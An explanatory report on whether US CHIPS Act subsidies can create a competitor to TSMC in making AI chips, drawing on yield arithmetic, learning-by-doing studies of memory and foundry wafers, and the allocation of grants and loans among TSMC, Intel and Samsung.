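# Do subsidies for chip factories create competition in AI chip supply?

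## How AI chips are made and what a second supplier would be

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. Most companies that design them, most notably Nvidia, own no factories. They pay a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced AI chips. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia are now spending large sums to bring this manufacturing within their borders, and the main American effort is the CHIPS Act of 2022. Its subsidies could help another company become a real alternative to TSMC, or they could help TSMC expand into new places.

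### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs its Blackwell family of processors, launched in 2024, but pays other companies to make them, which makes it a "fabless" firm. Its engineers lay out and simulate circuits of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI processors, and Nvidia counts them among its competitors.

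The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, compare the process to developing photographs. Machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, etch it, and repeat this layer by layer until the wafer carries many copies of the same chip. Probes test each copy, and the fab then cuts the wafer into individual pieces, known as dies. In the 1970s and 1980s, most chip companies handled every step from design to sale. Intel and Samsung still make chips they design themselves, and they are TSMC's established rivals for the most advanced processors.

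Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and is named in nanometres (5nm, 3nm, 2nm) or with a company label such as Intel's 18A. The nanometre figures were originally measurements but are now only labels. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area: shrinking every line on a chip by 30% reduces a circuit's area to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, which makes room for roughly twice as many. Processors made on the newest nodes are called leading-edge logic, a loose term that covers more than the very latest node. The Blackwell dies that TSMC makes in Arizona use a 4nm process, two generations behind its 2nm process, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia begins volume production of Blackwell chips in TSMC's Arizona fab* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026, 2nm brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for 3nm and 33% for 5nm, executives reported on the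 *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A would-be rival can therefore make a useful AI chip today without matching TSMC's latest node, but it needs to be ready for the node that designers will want when its own fab opens.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, largely decides what a chip costs. If a buyer pays by the wafer, the cost of a working die is the wafer's price divided by the number of working dies on it. Halve the yield and that cost doubles, so a foundry with half of TSMC's yield would have to charge half as much per wafer just to draw level. Large dies suffer most, because one bad defect can ruin a die whatever its size. In the simplest textbook model the yield is

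Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A die of 1 square centimetre then yields about 90%. A die of 8 square centimetres, near the largest that lithography machines can print in one exposure, yields about 45%. AI processors sit at the large end, so a published yield means little until one knows what the foundry was making. C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told analysts in July 2026 that the company's coming A14 node had reached a yield of close to 90%, but on a 256-megabit memory circuit. That is a good sign for the node. It is no forecast for an AI processor.

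A working Blackwell die still has to be joined to memory before it is a product. AI models move huge amounts of data between processor and memory, so designers put high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips with very wide connections, right beside the processor. Nvidia buys this memory from SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. Joining the stacks and the dies closely enough to act as one device is called advanced packaging. The main data-centre versions of Blackwell hold two large processor dies and eight memory stacks, joined using TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) technique. In October 2025 every TSMC plant for this step was in Taiwan, according to the trade outlet I-Connect007. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that nine months later Blackwell dies from TSMC's Arizona fab still went to Taiwan for packaging.

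Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do the final assembly and testing, and cloud providers and AI developers install the finished systems in data centres. A shortage at any step can hold up the rest. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that lead times have at times run past 12 months and that the company has paid premiums and deposits to secure capacity. A new foundry would relieve only one of these bottlenecks, and its dies would sit in storage unless there was enough memory and packaging capacity to use them.

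### What the CHIPS Act set out to do

The United States leads the world in chip design but has lost ground in fabrication. Its share of world fabrication capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, and in 2022 it made no leading-edge logic at commercial scale. *Semiconductors* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, takes these figures from a report by Boston Consulting Group and the chip industry's trade association. A falling share does not by itself mean that American fabs closed. Much of the capacity added in those decades was in Taiwan and South Korea. The figures are also based on where fabs are located, regardless of who owns them.

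A global chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 made the decline a political problem, and President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. It put $50 billion into a fund, $39 billion of it for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States, and added a tax credit for the same kind of investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the official aims as increasing domestic capacity, addressing weak points in the supply chain and improving the competitiveness of the semiconductor and technology industries. Some members of Congress also wanted the chips used in weapons to be made domestically. The law directs the Department of Commerce, which hands out the money, to favour applicants who fill gaps in domestic supply across a range of nodes and who offer a secure supply for national security and critical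 infrastructure. Commerce aimed for at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, and estimates that the projects it has funded will raise the American share of leading-edge logic from zero to 20% by 2030.

### Three goals behind the word "competition"

None of these aims requires a new company. "Competitiveness" in the Act refers to the standing of American industry, which a foreign company's fab in the United States can improve. Competition among suppliers is different, and in debates about chip subsidies people tend to use "competition" for three goals at once: more AI chips in total; factories in more places, so that an earthquake or a blockade in one place does not stop world supply; and more independent companies, so that a buyer who dislikes one seller's price, quality or delivery date can go to another.

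TSMC's first Arizona fab adds capacity and a new location, but not a second supplier. In October 2025 the heads of Nvidia and TSMC's Arizona business marked the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States, in Phoenix. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* describes the event as the start of volume production. The gain from the new location is incomplete while the packaging happens elsewhere. In July 2026 the first GB300 chips from Phoenix, a newer Blackwell product, still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, according to TechNews' *輝達首批美國生產 GB300 晶片台積電 Fab 21 下線，但還要運回台灣封裝* (2026). Nvidia buys the Phoenix wafer from the same company that supplies it from Taiwan, so the fab would not give it an alternative supplier if TSMC raised its prices, ran into trouble with a new process or gave scarce capacity to another customer.

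Packaging AI chips in the United States would remove the need to send them abroad for that step, but it would not give buyers an alternative to TSMC's dies. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Amkor, an American packaging company building a plant in Arizona, had signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging there. Nvidia is prepaying Amkor $1.5 billion for the same purpose, according to *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amkor is a separate company, but it would be packaging dies that TSMC makes.

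Other changes in supply can also meet one goal without meeting another. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, which will add capacity where most of the world's capacity already is. If Samsung won large orders for AI processors at its plants in South Korea, buyers would gain an independent supplier without a new fab in the United States.

The official measures track the first two goals. According to GAO, Commerce defines a cluster as a compact area with several commercial-scale fabs "owned and operated by one or more companies". TSMC alone could in principle meet that definition and supply the 20%, though Commerce also gave large awards to Intel and Samsung, both possible rivals. Congress never wrote a target for competition into the Act, so it would be unfair to call the Act a failure for missing one, but a rising American share would not prove that TSMC has a competitor.

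### Tests for a second supplier

In this report, a second supplier is a company independent of TSMC that can make leading-edge AI chips in volume, at a yield and price that buyers accept.

The first test of a second supplier is volume, because a pilot line or a single product does little for a buyer who needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Outsiders can easily misjudge this. Nvidia names both TSMC and Samsung as foundries that make its wafers, but the list does not separate AI processors from its chips for games, cars and networking, so it does not show that Samsung is a second supplier of AI processors.

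The second test is whether the foundry achieves acceptable yield on the chips buyers want. A foundry with poor yield can still win customers for a while by selling at a loss, and a government can cover that loss, so a signed contract is weak evidence of acceptable yield unless some of its terms are known.

The third is outside customers for AI chips. A company that fills a fab with its own processors has shown that it can manufacture, but it has not given Nvidia or Amazon another supplier. Engineering is only one obstacle to winning outside orders. Nvidia lists both Intel and Samsung among its competitors, and a chip designer may hesitate to show a rival its plans and let that rival control its place in the production queue. Adapting a design to a particular manufacturing process also takes time. A test chip or a letter of intent is therefore weaker evidence of a second supplier than an order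 in production.

The fourth test is whether a supplier can fund the next node, and it is the hardest because of the money required. Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, more than the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provides for factories over several years and across many companies. TSMC can fund this from its own business. In the second quarter of 2026, its operations generated about 783 billion Taiwan dollars in cash, roughly 1.6 times its capital investment. A rival with few customers lacks that cash flow. Unless its foundry orders, its other businesses or a government can fund it for the next five to seven years, it may pass the other tests at one node and drop out before the next.

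Passing only some of these tests still has some value. Even a supplier that is credible only for the next node may give buyers some bargaining power.

### Why announced investment does not measure the effect of a subsidy

Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened without the subsidy. If a company would have spent $10 billion anyway and spends $12 billion with a grant, the additional investment is $2 billion. Nobody can observe what the company would have spent without the grant, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier plans, from similar companies that got no money, or from a model.

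Announced totals are a poor substitute, partly because they are uncertain. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When an analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation". On 4 December 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that Wei had announced another $100 billion, for a "potential" total of $365 billion. On the same day, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed a total of $265 billion. The two totals differ by $100 billion, more than twice the size of the CHIPS Act's factory fund.

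Political pressure also raises the investment totals. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that awards of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC and Micron, an American memory maker, have both brought their awards below 4% by promising more investment. Neither gave up any of its award, and Micron's grew by $275 million. Promises of more investment make the government's deal look better, but they don't show that the grants caused any of the extra spending.

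Construction dates don't show whether the subsidies caused a fab to be built either, because companies expected the money before the Act became law. GAO notes that TSMC began building its first Arizona fab before then and later received $2.9 billion for it. But a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chipmakers were hiring in anticipation of federal money from June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, reportedly held back construction plans in New York until the Act passed. TSMC postponed production at its second Arizona fab by at least a year and gave uncertainty about its award as one reason. Such statements suggest that the money affected timing, though a company negotiating a grant has an interest in making them.

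How much investment is additional also depends on whether one counts investment in the United States or worldwide. A fab that a company moves from Taiwan to Arizona is wholly additional for the United States but adds nothing to world capacity.

Commerce tried to deal with the problem before it made awards. Its officials estimated how profitable each project would be without a grant, then calculated how much money would raise the profit to the minimum at which the company would invest. This was the right amount to estimate, but the estimates relied partly on the applicants' own forecasts, and applicants could hope for more money by forecasting less profit. According to GAO, Commerce tried to discourage this by negotiating agreements for 27 of the 40 projects that require the company to share its profits with the government if they rise far enough above the forecast.

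## What economic theory and wafer prices say about subsidising a rival

Commerce Department officials worked out how much money would persuade a company to build a fab, but that amount may not allow the fab to sell wafers at a price buyers will accept. Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, and TSMC has made advanced processors in far larger numbers than anyone else, so a newcomer with the same machines would still start at a cost disadvantage. Economists have tried to measure that disadvantage since the 1980s, first with memory chips and more recently with the prices fabless firms pay for wafers.

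### Why past output favours the leader

A fab gets better at making a chip by making it. Temperature, timing, the strength of the chemicals and the amount of dust in the air all have to be right, and engineers find the right settings largely by trial and error. When a fab starts making a new memory chip, often 95% of the chips fail, according to Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*. As the engineers correct one detail after another, yield rises and the cost of each working chip falls. Economists call this learning by doing and usually describe it with a simple formula:

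cost = a × (past output)^γ

Here "cost" is the cost of making one more unit, a stands for wages, materials and everything else that affects that cost, and γ (gamma) is a negative number that sets the speed of learning. Every doubling of past output multiplies the cost by 2^γ, so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^γ. If γ is −0.36, the learning rate is about 22%, and a wafer that costs $10,000 to make will cost about $7,800 after one doubling and $6,100 after two.

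A newcomer that has made 1,000 wafers can double its total output, and get its next 22% saving, by making only 1,000 more, while a company that has made a million needs another million. That gives the newcomer some hope of catching up, but it has to find buyers for its early wafers, which are its most expensive.

A fab's costs don't fall just because its machines keep running, although the formula makes learning look automatic. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the cost savings to deliberate work on raising yield, so a subsidised fab needs money for engineers as well as for wafers.

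A leader can also use its prices to stay ahead. Each wafer it sells today makes later wafers cheaper to produce, so it may accept a lower profit now in return for more experience. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, did this at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s, cutting prices every quarter even when the market did not require it. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which Chang recalled that many people thought this foolish, and that the company's market share kept growing. The same researchers think that TSMC still prices this way. In their main paper, they estimate that between 2004 and 2019 Taiwanese wafers would typically have cost 9% more, and Japanese wafers only 2% more, if suppliers had ignored the value of experience when setting prices.

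A lead of this kind may not keep growing. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied a model in which two firms compete on price for one buyer after another, and each sale lowers the winner's costs. Under some conditions they found "increasing dominance", meaning that the firm that is ahead is more likely to win the next sale. This always happens if firms care either very little or a great deal about future profits, and in those cases the leader's chances also improve as its lead grows. But Cabral and Riordan also constructed examples in which the leader has no such advantage. This can happen when the leader has nothing left to learn, because only the firm that is still learning can reduce its future costs by pricing low to win a sale.

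When they added running costs that a firm avoids by leaving the market, they got a theory of predatory pricing, in which a firm prices low partly to push its competitor out. A subsidy could help a rival survive this, but it could also be wasted if the leader responds by cutting its prices further and the rival never gets enough orders to learn.

### When learning justifies a subsidy

Learning by doing, which defenders of chip subsidies often cite, justifies a subsidy only if it benefits somebody other than the company. A company that will keep all the savings from its own experience has good reason to pay for that experience itself, by selling its first wafers at a loss and earning the money back later. Goldberg and colleagues argue that where firms capture the full benefit of learning, their own production decisions are already the best ones for society, unless the market fails in some other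 way. Lenders might refuse to finance ten years of losses, for example, but then the problem is with lending.

Learning spillovers, the cost reductions that one producer gains from another's experience, are the classic example. A company that can't charge for what others learn from it will produce less than would be best for everyone, and a subsidy can correct that. But the companies that learn from it may be abroad, so American taxpayers could pay for experience that lowers costs in South Korea, or even at TSMC.

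Market concentration provides a different argument for subsidies, one closer to the idea of a second supplier. If a new foundry wins a tenth of the orders for AI chips and TSMC cuts its price by 5% to keep the rest, buyers save money on every wafer they still buy from TSMC. The new foundry can't charge them for that saving, so the benefit to buyers may be much larger than the foundry's own profit.

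But two suppliers each learn less than one would. With a 22% learning rate and no spillovers, two firms that split production equally have unit costs about 28% higher than a single firm that made everything (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28). Buyers get a lower price only if competition reduces the seller's markup by more than that. Goldberg and colleagues say that learning can produce a dominant firm that charges high markups, but also that a subsidy can move production to firms that are worse at it.

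Reliability is another benefit that a supplier can't fully charge for. Suppose an AI server needs ten parts from different companies, each available 99% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are then available about 90% of the time, or about 60% if each is available only 95% of the time. A company that pays for a backup supplier also protects everyone else in the chain, but since the others don't contribute, it will probably buy less backup than they would all want. Goldberg and colleagues cite Elliott, Golub and Leduc's *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2022) for an analysis of how such effects may justify permanent subsidies in supply chains this complex.

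If a rival lacks only experience, the government can stop subsidising it once it has caught up. But a backup supplier that costs more than the leader will keep costing more, so its subsidy would have to be permanent. The reliability argument also doesn't always require a new company, since TSMC's own fabs in Arizona give buyers some protection against a disaster in Taiwan.

Governments often also argue that chip factories encourage people to acquire skills. Goldberg and colleagues doubt the evidence for this, because Taiwan invested heavily in education before it had a chip industry, and it's hard to tell which caused which.

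### Evidence from memory chips

Japan's entry into the market for 16K memory chips (which store about 16,000 bits each) in the late 1970s is the best-known test of whether a government can create a competitor in this way. Japan gave its chipmakers little in direct subsidies. American companies complained instead that the big Japanese electronics firms, which both made and bought chips, bought from each other and shut foreigners out. A closed home market guarantees sales, which give firms experience that lowers the cost of their exports.

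Baldwin and Krugman modelled this market with six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones, and set the model to reproduce the actual prices and market shares from 1978 to 1983. To match the small American share in Japan, they had to assume a hidden barrier equivalent to a 26% tariff. When they removed the barrier, the Japanese firms lost their protected sales and made fewer chips, which raised their costs and reduced their sales further. In the model, no Japanese firm then found it worthwhile to enter, one more American firm did, and prices fell in both countries.

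In the model, protection created competitors but made Japan poorer, because Japanese buyers paid more for chips and the producers' gains did not make up for it. When Baldwin and Krugman simulated a trade war in which each country put a 100% tariff on the other's chips, Japan's benefit from the market fell to less than a third of its free-trade level.

The paper advises caution about this simulation's results. With no data on costs, it infers them by assuming that firms made zero profit. To explain why so many firms survived, it also has to assume much weaker competition than standard theory does, which suggests that the model exaggerates the advantage of size. If so, protection mattered less than the simulation found. The model also treats the 16K chip in isolation. Japanese firms went on to dominate the next generation, the 64K chip, and if experience with one helped with the other, Japan's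 policy looks better than it does in the model.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested whether experience carries over in this way. They used quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chip by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, and inferred each company's costs from the market price and its market share. The learning rate averaged 20%, with estimates for individual generations ranging from 10% to 27%. A company learned about three times as much from an extra chip of its own as from an extra chip made by another company, whether or not the two companies were in the same country.

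That last result weakens the case for subsidising a national industry. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a country that subsidises its own chipmakers is partly paying for "an international public good", and that the spillovers gave no clear reason to favour domestic firms over foreign ones.

They found that experience with one generation of chip clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Between the 16K and 64K chips, seven companies entered the market and five left, as one would expect if competition largely restarted with each generation. A would-be rival could therefore skip a generation and begin the next on nearly equal terms. But a generation lasted three to five years, and an advantage that a government bought with public money might last no longer.

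In all studies of this kind, the effect of past output is hard to separate from that of other things that make chips cheaper, such as better machines, because both grow over time. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate hardly changed, but the estimate for one-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%.

### Evidence from wafer prices

Memory chips from different companies are nearly interchangeable, but processors are not. There was little evidence on how foundries learn to make processors until Goldberg and colleagues obtained data from the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry association that surveys fabless firms every quarter about their wafer purchases. The researchers had 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, which give the price, the number of wafers, their technical features and the country of the foundry. The survey covers about a fifth of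 the wafers that foundries made for fabless firms. Taiwan produced 56% of the wafers in the data and the United States 7%.

In place of past output, the latest version of the paper (February 2026) uses a broader measure of experience:

experience = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other suppliers' output of this technology

A "technology" here is roughly a node. The weights α and μ set how much a foundry's production on other nodes, and foreign foundries' production on this node, count towards its experience. If α is 0.18, 100 wafers that a foundry made on its other nodes give it as much experience as 18 made on this one. If μ is 0.14, 100 wafers that foreign foundries made on this node give it as much experience as 14 of its own. The 1 only keeps experience from being zero before production starts. Cost then falls with experience as before: cost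 = a × (experience)^γ.

The survey records prices, so the researchers had to estimate costs from them. They first estimated how strongly buyers react to price differences, to work out how large a markup each supplier could charge. They then estimated the discount that a supplier gives in order to gain experience. Removing both effects from the price left an estimate of cost for each country, technology and quarter. They compared these costs with experience, after adjusting for wages, wafer complexity, and other differences between countries, technologies and periods.

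A foundry's own learning is hard to separate from what it picks up from others, so the study relies on late entrants. Taiwan and Japan were early producers of 90nm chips, and their prices began high and fell quickly. China came later, started at a much lower price, and then cut it only slowly. This makes sense if a late entrant benefits from what earlier producers have already worked out, because it would start at a lower price and have less left to gain. Judged only by China's own output, Chinese foundries would seem to have learned hardly anything. The other late entrants show the same price pattern in the next group of technologies, from 89nm down to 50nm.

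The estimates therefore depend heavily on which kinds of learning the model allows:

| Sources of learning in the model | γ | α | μ | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | −0.07 | – | – | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other technologies | −0.19 | 0.17 | – | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

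Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last version. Its learning rate stays between 22% and 23% when they change their assumptions about how foundries compete. It is also close to the 20–30% they quote for memory chips, although Irwin and Klenow reported an average at the bottom of that range.

The two studies differ more on spillovers. A foundry learns about seven times as much from each of its own wafers as from a foreign one (1 ÷ 0.14), compared with three times in memory. Foreign output can still matter more in total, because the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as much as any one foundry. Experience does carry over between technologies, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage because TSMC starts each new node with experience from all its old ones.

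### What it would cost to close the gap

These estimates make it possible to put a rough figure on the disadvantage of a new rival. Suppose that only two companies make a certain kind of wafer, and that the leader has made eight units for every one that the rival has made. A unit could be 100,000 wafers; the size makes no difference. If neither learns from the other, the ratio of the rival's cost to the leader's is

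(8 ÷ 1)^0.36 ≈ 2.1

Now let them learn from each other, with μ = 0.14. The leader's experience is 8 + 0.14 × 1 = 8.14, and the rival's is 1 + 0.14 × 8 = 2.12. The ratio becomes

(8.14 ÷ 2.12)^0.36 ≈ 1.6

To close the gap, the subsidy must equal the rival's unit cost minus the leader's. Suppose a wafer costs the leader $10,000. Using the study's cost ratios, it would cost the rival about $21,100 without spillovers and $16,200 with them, so the government would have to pay about $11,100 or $6,200 per wafer. For a hypothetical fab that makes 240,000 wafers a year, the subsidy would start at about $2.7 billion or $1.5 billion a year.

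The figure of 2.1 shows what would happen if know-how stopped flowing but learning otherwise worked as the full model describes. If spillovers don't exist at all, the relevant estimate is instead in the first row of the table, where γ is only −0.07 and the rival's cost would be just 15% higher than the leader's.

How long the government has to pay depends on how much the rival sells. If the two companies make equal amounts from now on, the gap falls from 62% to 30% by the time each has made three more units. If the leader keeps making eight wafers for every one the rival makes, the percentage gap never narrows. To narrow it, a subsidy therefore has to win the rival a larger share of orders, not just keep a small fab open.

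It also matters a great deal who receives the money. Say a subsidy leads to one extra unit of production. If the rival makes it, the rival's cost falls from 62% above the leader's to 42% above. If the leader makes it, the gap widens slightly, to 65%. The rival does pick up something from the leader's extra production, but the leader gains more. (If the leader merely moves production from one country to another, total output is the same and the formula shows no change.)

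Matching TSMC when a new node opens is even harder than entering an existing one, because the spillovers in the model come only from other suppliers' output of the same technology, and there is none yet. Each company's experience then consists entirely of what it has learned on its older nodes. If the rival has made an eighth as many wafers as the leader on those nodes too, its costs begin at 2.1 times the leader's. If processors were like the memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied, where little learning carried over between generations, the two would start a new node with almost equal costs.

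The example assumes that both companies pay the same for labour and materials and make wafers of the same quality. If fewer of the rival's chips work, buyers will want a further discount. The example also compares costs rather than prices. TSMC may charge well above its costs, and a smaller subsidy would then let the rival match its prices, at least until TSMC lowered them. More producers would also reduce the cost gap, because each would add to the experience the rival can draw on.

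The example also leaves out the cost of building the fab, which CHIPS Act grants help to pay. A grant can make a fab worth building and still leave its wafers too expensive to sell. The company might use the money it saves on construction to lower its prices, but the grant gives it no particular reason to. A payment for each wafer sold would give it a reason, as would guaranteed orders, which Japanese chipmakers in effect got from their closed market.

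### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers' own results have changed a lot between versions. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of the first version, gives a learning rate of 3.4% from a foundry's own output of a technology, and 4.7% when its other technologies count as well. In October 2025, Goldberg and colleagues presented a rate of 44% for the full model, with a confidence interval from 21% to 60%. Four months later it was 22.3%. Revisions are normal in unfinished research, but here they change the answer. Putting each set of numbers into the example above gives very different subsidies:

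| Estimates used | γ | μ | Rival's unit cost (leader = 100) | Subsidy that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues, February 2026 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 162 | 62 |
| The same, if know-how stops flowing | −0.36 | 0 | 211 | 111 |
| Goldberg and colleagues, October 2025 | −0.83 | 0.05 | 427 | 327 |
| Irwin and Klenow, memory chips | −0.32 | 0.30 | 133 | 33 |

In all of them, a rival with little experience has higher costs, but none gives a precise estimate of how much higher. Even in the latest version, the statistical uncertainty about μ alone means the rival's cost could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2 times the leader's.

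A deeper worry is that Chinese foundries, which entered late, may have started with low costs because their government paid part of them until the foundries had experience of their own, rather than because they had learned from others. The model adjusts for subsidies that stay constant over time, but not for one that starts large and then fades. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but think it is unlikely to be the full explanation because late entrants in other countries also started with low costs. However, those countries subsidised chipmaking too. If early subsidies explain part of the pattern, spillovers are weaker than the study suggests, and a government that relied on its figures would budget too little.

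The data also don't identify individual foundries, so the model treats each country as one supplier. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but it lumps competitors together in the United States. A foreign company's fab also counts as part of the host country's supplier. If TSMC taught its own staff at a plant abroad how to make a chip, the study would record a spillover from Taiwan to another country, even though the knowledge had stayed inside the company. The researchers list foreign investment among the possible sources of the spillovers they found. This matters to anyone hoping to create a competitor to TSMC, because the survey can't show how much of the spillover reached independent companies.

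The study estimates subsidies only indirectly. After accounting for experience, wages and other factors, it finds that costs in every other country were lower than in Taiwan, by 4.3% in the United States and up to 6.8% in Japan, and it attributes this difference to production subsidies. But any other advantage that the model doesn't measure would also be counted as a subsidy. The estimate for the United States was 8.2% in October 2025, almost twice as high. All these figures are far smaller than the subsidy in the example, which equals 38% of the rival's costs. If they are roughly right, no government in the sample paid its foundries nearly that much on average, although an average over 16 years could hide a large payment at the start of a node.

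This evidence may not apply to AI chips. The survey data stop in 2019, before the boom in demand for AI chips and before the CHIPS Act, and they leave out memory and the cost of advanced packaging. In the model, buyers care only about current prices and quality, and they are estimated to switch very easily. A foundry that raises its price by 5% while others hold theirs would lose more than half its orders. A company that has spent years fitting an AI processor to one foundry's process is unlikely to switch that easily. If switching is slow, a rival will need longer to win the volume from which it could learn, even at a good price. The February 2026 paper also does not yet simulate the effect of any subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues were still working on that, including the case where several countries subsidise at once, which they think could leave everyone better off if experience spreads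 across borders.

Companies partly control whether know-how spreads between foundries. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that fabless customers and equipment makers carry much of it, but stress that firms can also choose to withhold it. Japanese chipmakers shared much less with Korean ones because they expected to compete with them later. TSMC would have the same reason to limit what it shares with a rival that a government was subsidising to take its customers. In the example, ending all sharing raises the necessary subsidy from $6,200 to $11,100 a wafer.

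## Who received CHIPS Act money and on what terms

The CHIPS Act pays companies to build factories rather than to sell wafers, and it does so in two ways. The Department of Commerce chooses projects and negotiates a grant, and sometimes a loan, for each one. The Section 48D tax credit is available at the same percentage to any company that builds a qualifying factory. A company with large building plans gets several times as much from the credit as from a grant, although the grants have had most of the attention.

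### How Commerce divided the grants and loans

Companies sent in 103 applications. By July 2025 Commerce had chosen 40 projects from 19 companies and promised them $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans, GAO found in its audit of December 2025. About 59% of the award money is for projects that plan to make leading-edge logic and 20% for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three of the recipients make advanced processors for other companies, or want to:

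| Company | Projects | Grants ($ billion) | Loans ($ billion) | Share of the three companies' grants | Share of their grants and loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 3 | 6.565 | 5.0 | 34% | 48% |
| Intel | 6 | 7.865 | – | 41% | 33% |
| Samsung | 4 | 4.745 | – | 25% | 20% |

Whether Commerce favoured the leader, TSMC, depends on whether loans are counted. Intel and Samsung together won almost twice as much in grants as TSMC did. If loans are included at face value, TSMC is the largest recipient in the programme, with nearly as much as Intel and Samsung combined.

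A loan is worth less to TSMC than its face value, though, because TSMC has to pay it back. The company gains only the difference between the government's terms and a bank's. The Act set aside $6 billion to support up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, which suggests that they cost taxpayers roughly 8 cents for each dollar lent or guaranteed. At that rate, TSMC's $5 billion loan would cost about $400 million, and counting the loan at that amount lowers TSMC's share of the three companies' aid from 48% to 36%. The actual cost of this loan could be higher or lower.

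GAO's totals also leave out Secure Enclave, a separate $3.5 billion programme to secure advanced chips for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Intel's award from it is $3.2 billion. Including that award raises Intel's grants to $11.1 billion and lowers TSMC's share of the three companies' grants to 29%, so most of their grant money went to rivals of the incumbent, TSMC.

It is hard to tell how much of the CHIPS Act money will pay for factories that outside designers can use. *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by Borges, Deng and Heng for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes 45% of the incentives to foundries and 50% to companies that design and make their own chips. But Intel and Samsung make chips both for themselves and for other companies, and an award table doesn't show which a given fab will make.

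### What officials looked for

The Commerce Department judged applications on six criteria. The most important was the project's value for economic and national security. The others were commercial viability, the applicant's financial strength, technical readiness, workforce plans, and wider benefits such as research and investment in the local community.

Several of these favour companies that are already doing well. To judge commercial viability, officials looked at the size and strength of an applicant's customer base and at advance orders and payments. To judge financial strength, they looked at market share, profits, cash flow and credit risk. If the applicant had a parent company, they asked whether the parent would share its customers and suppliers. Congress had already required applicants to identify potential customers and show that they could keep a factory going financially.

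These criteria are reasonable, since a fab without customers wastes public money, but they are the hardest for a new foundry to meet. Chip designers won't commit a processor to a factory that may never open, and the factory is harder to finance until they do. An established foundry doesn't have this problem. GAO's audit doesn't name the unsuccessful applicants, so readers can't tell from it whether the criteria kept out a challenger or no serious one applied.

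National security considerations worked partly in the opposite direction. Officials gave weight to whether a project would make chips that come mostly from Asia. They also considered an applicant's record of military work and whether it had handled classified projects, which is more likely to help Intel than TSMC. Officials accepted some commercial risk as well. They chose one project despite worrying that customers would be slow to adopt a new technology, on condition that the company took steps to reduce that risk.

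The method for setting the amounts should also have helped weaker companies. Commerce aimed to raise each project's expected profit to the minimum at which the company would invest, so a struggling rival would need a larger grant than TSMC for the same fab. But Commerce had also said that grants would generally cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, and that grants and loans together would generally stay within 35%. According to its documents, one reason for keeping to such ranges was to avoid the appearance that some companies had received unfairly large awards. The ranges left little room to help a rival with a large cost disadvantage, which might need a grant well over 15%. The awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of capital cost, with a median of 14.2%.

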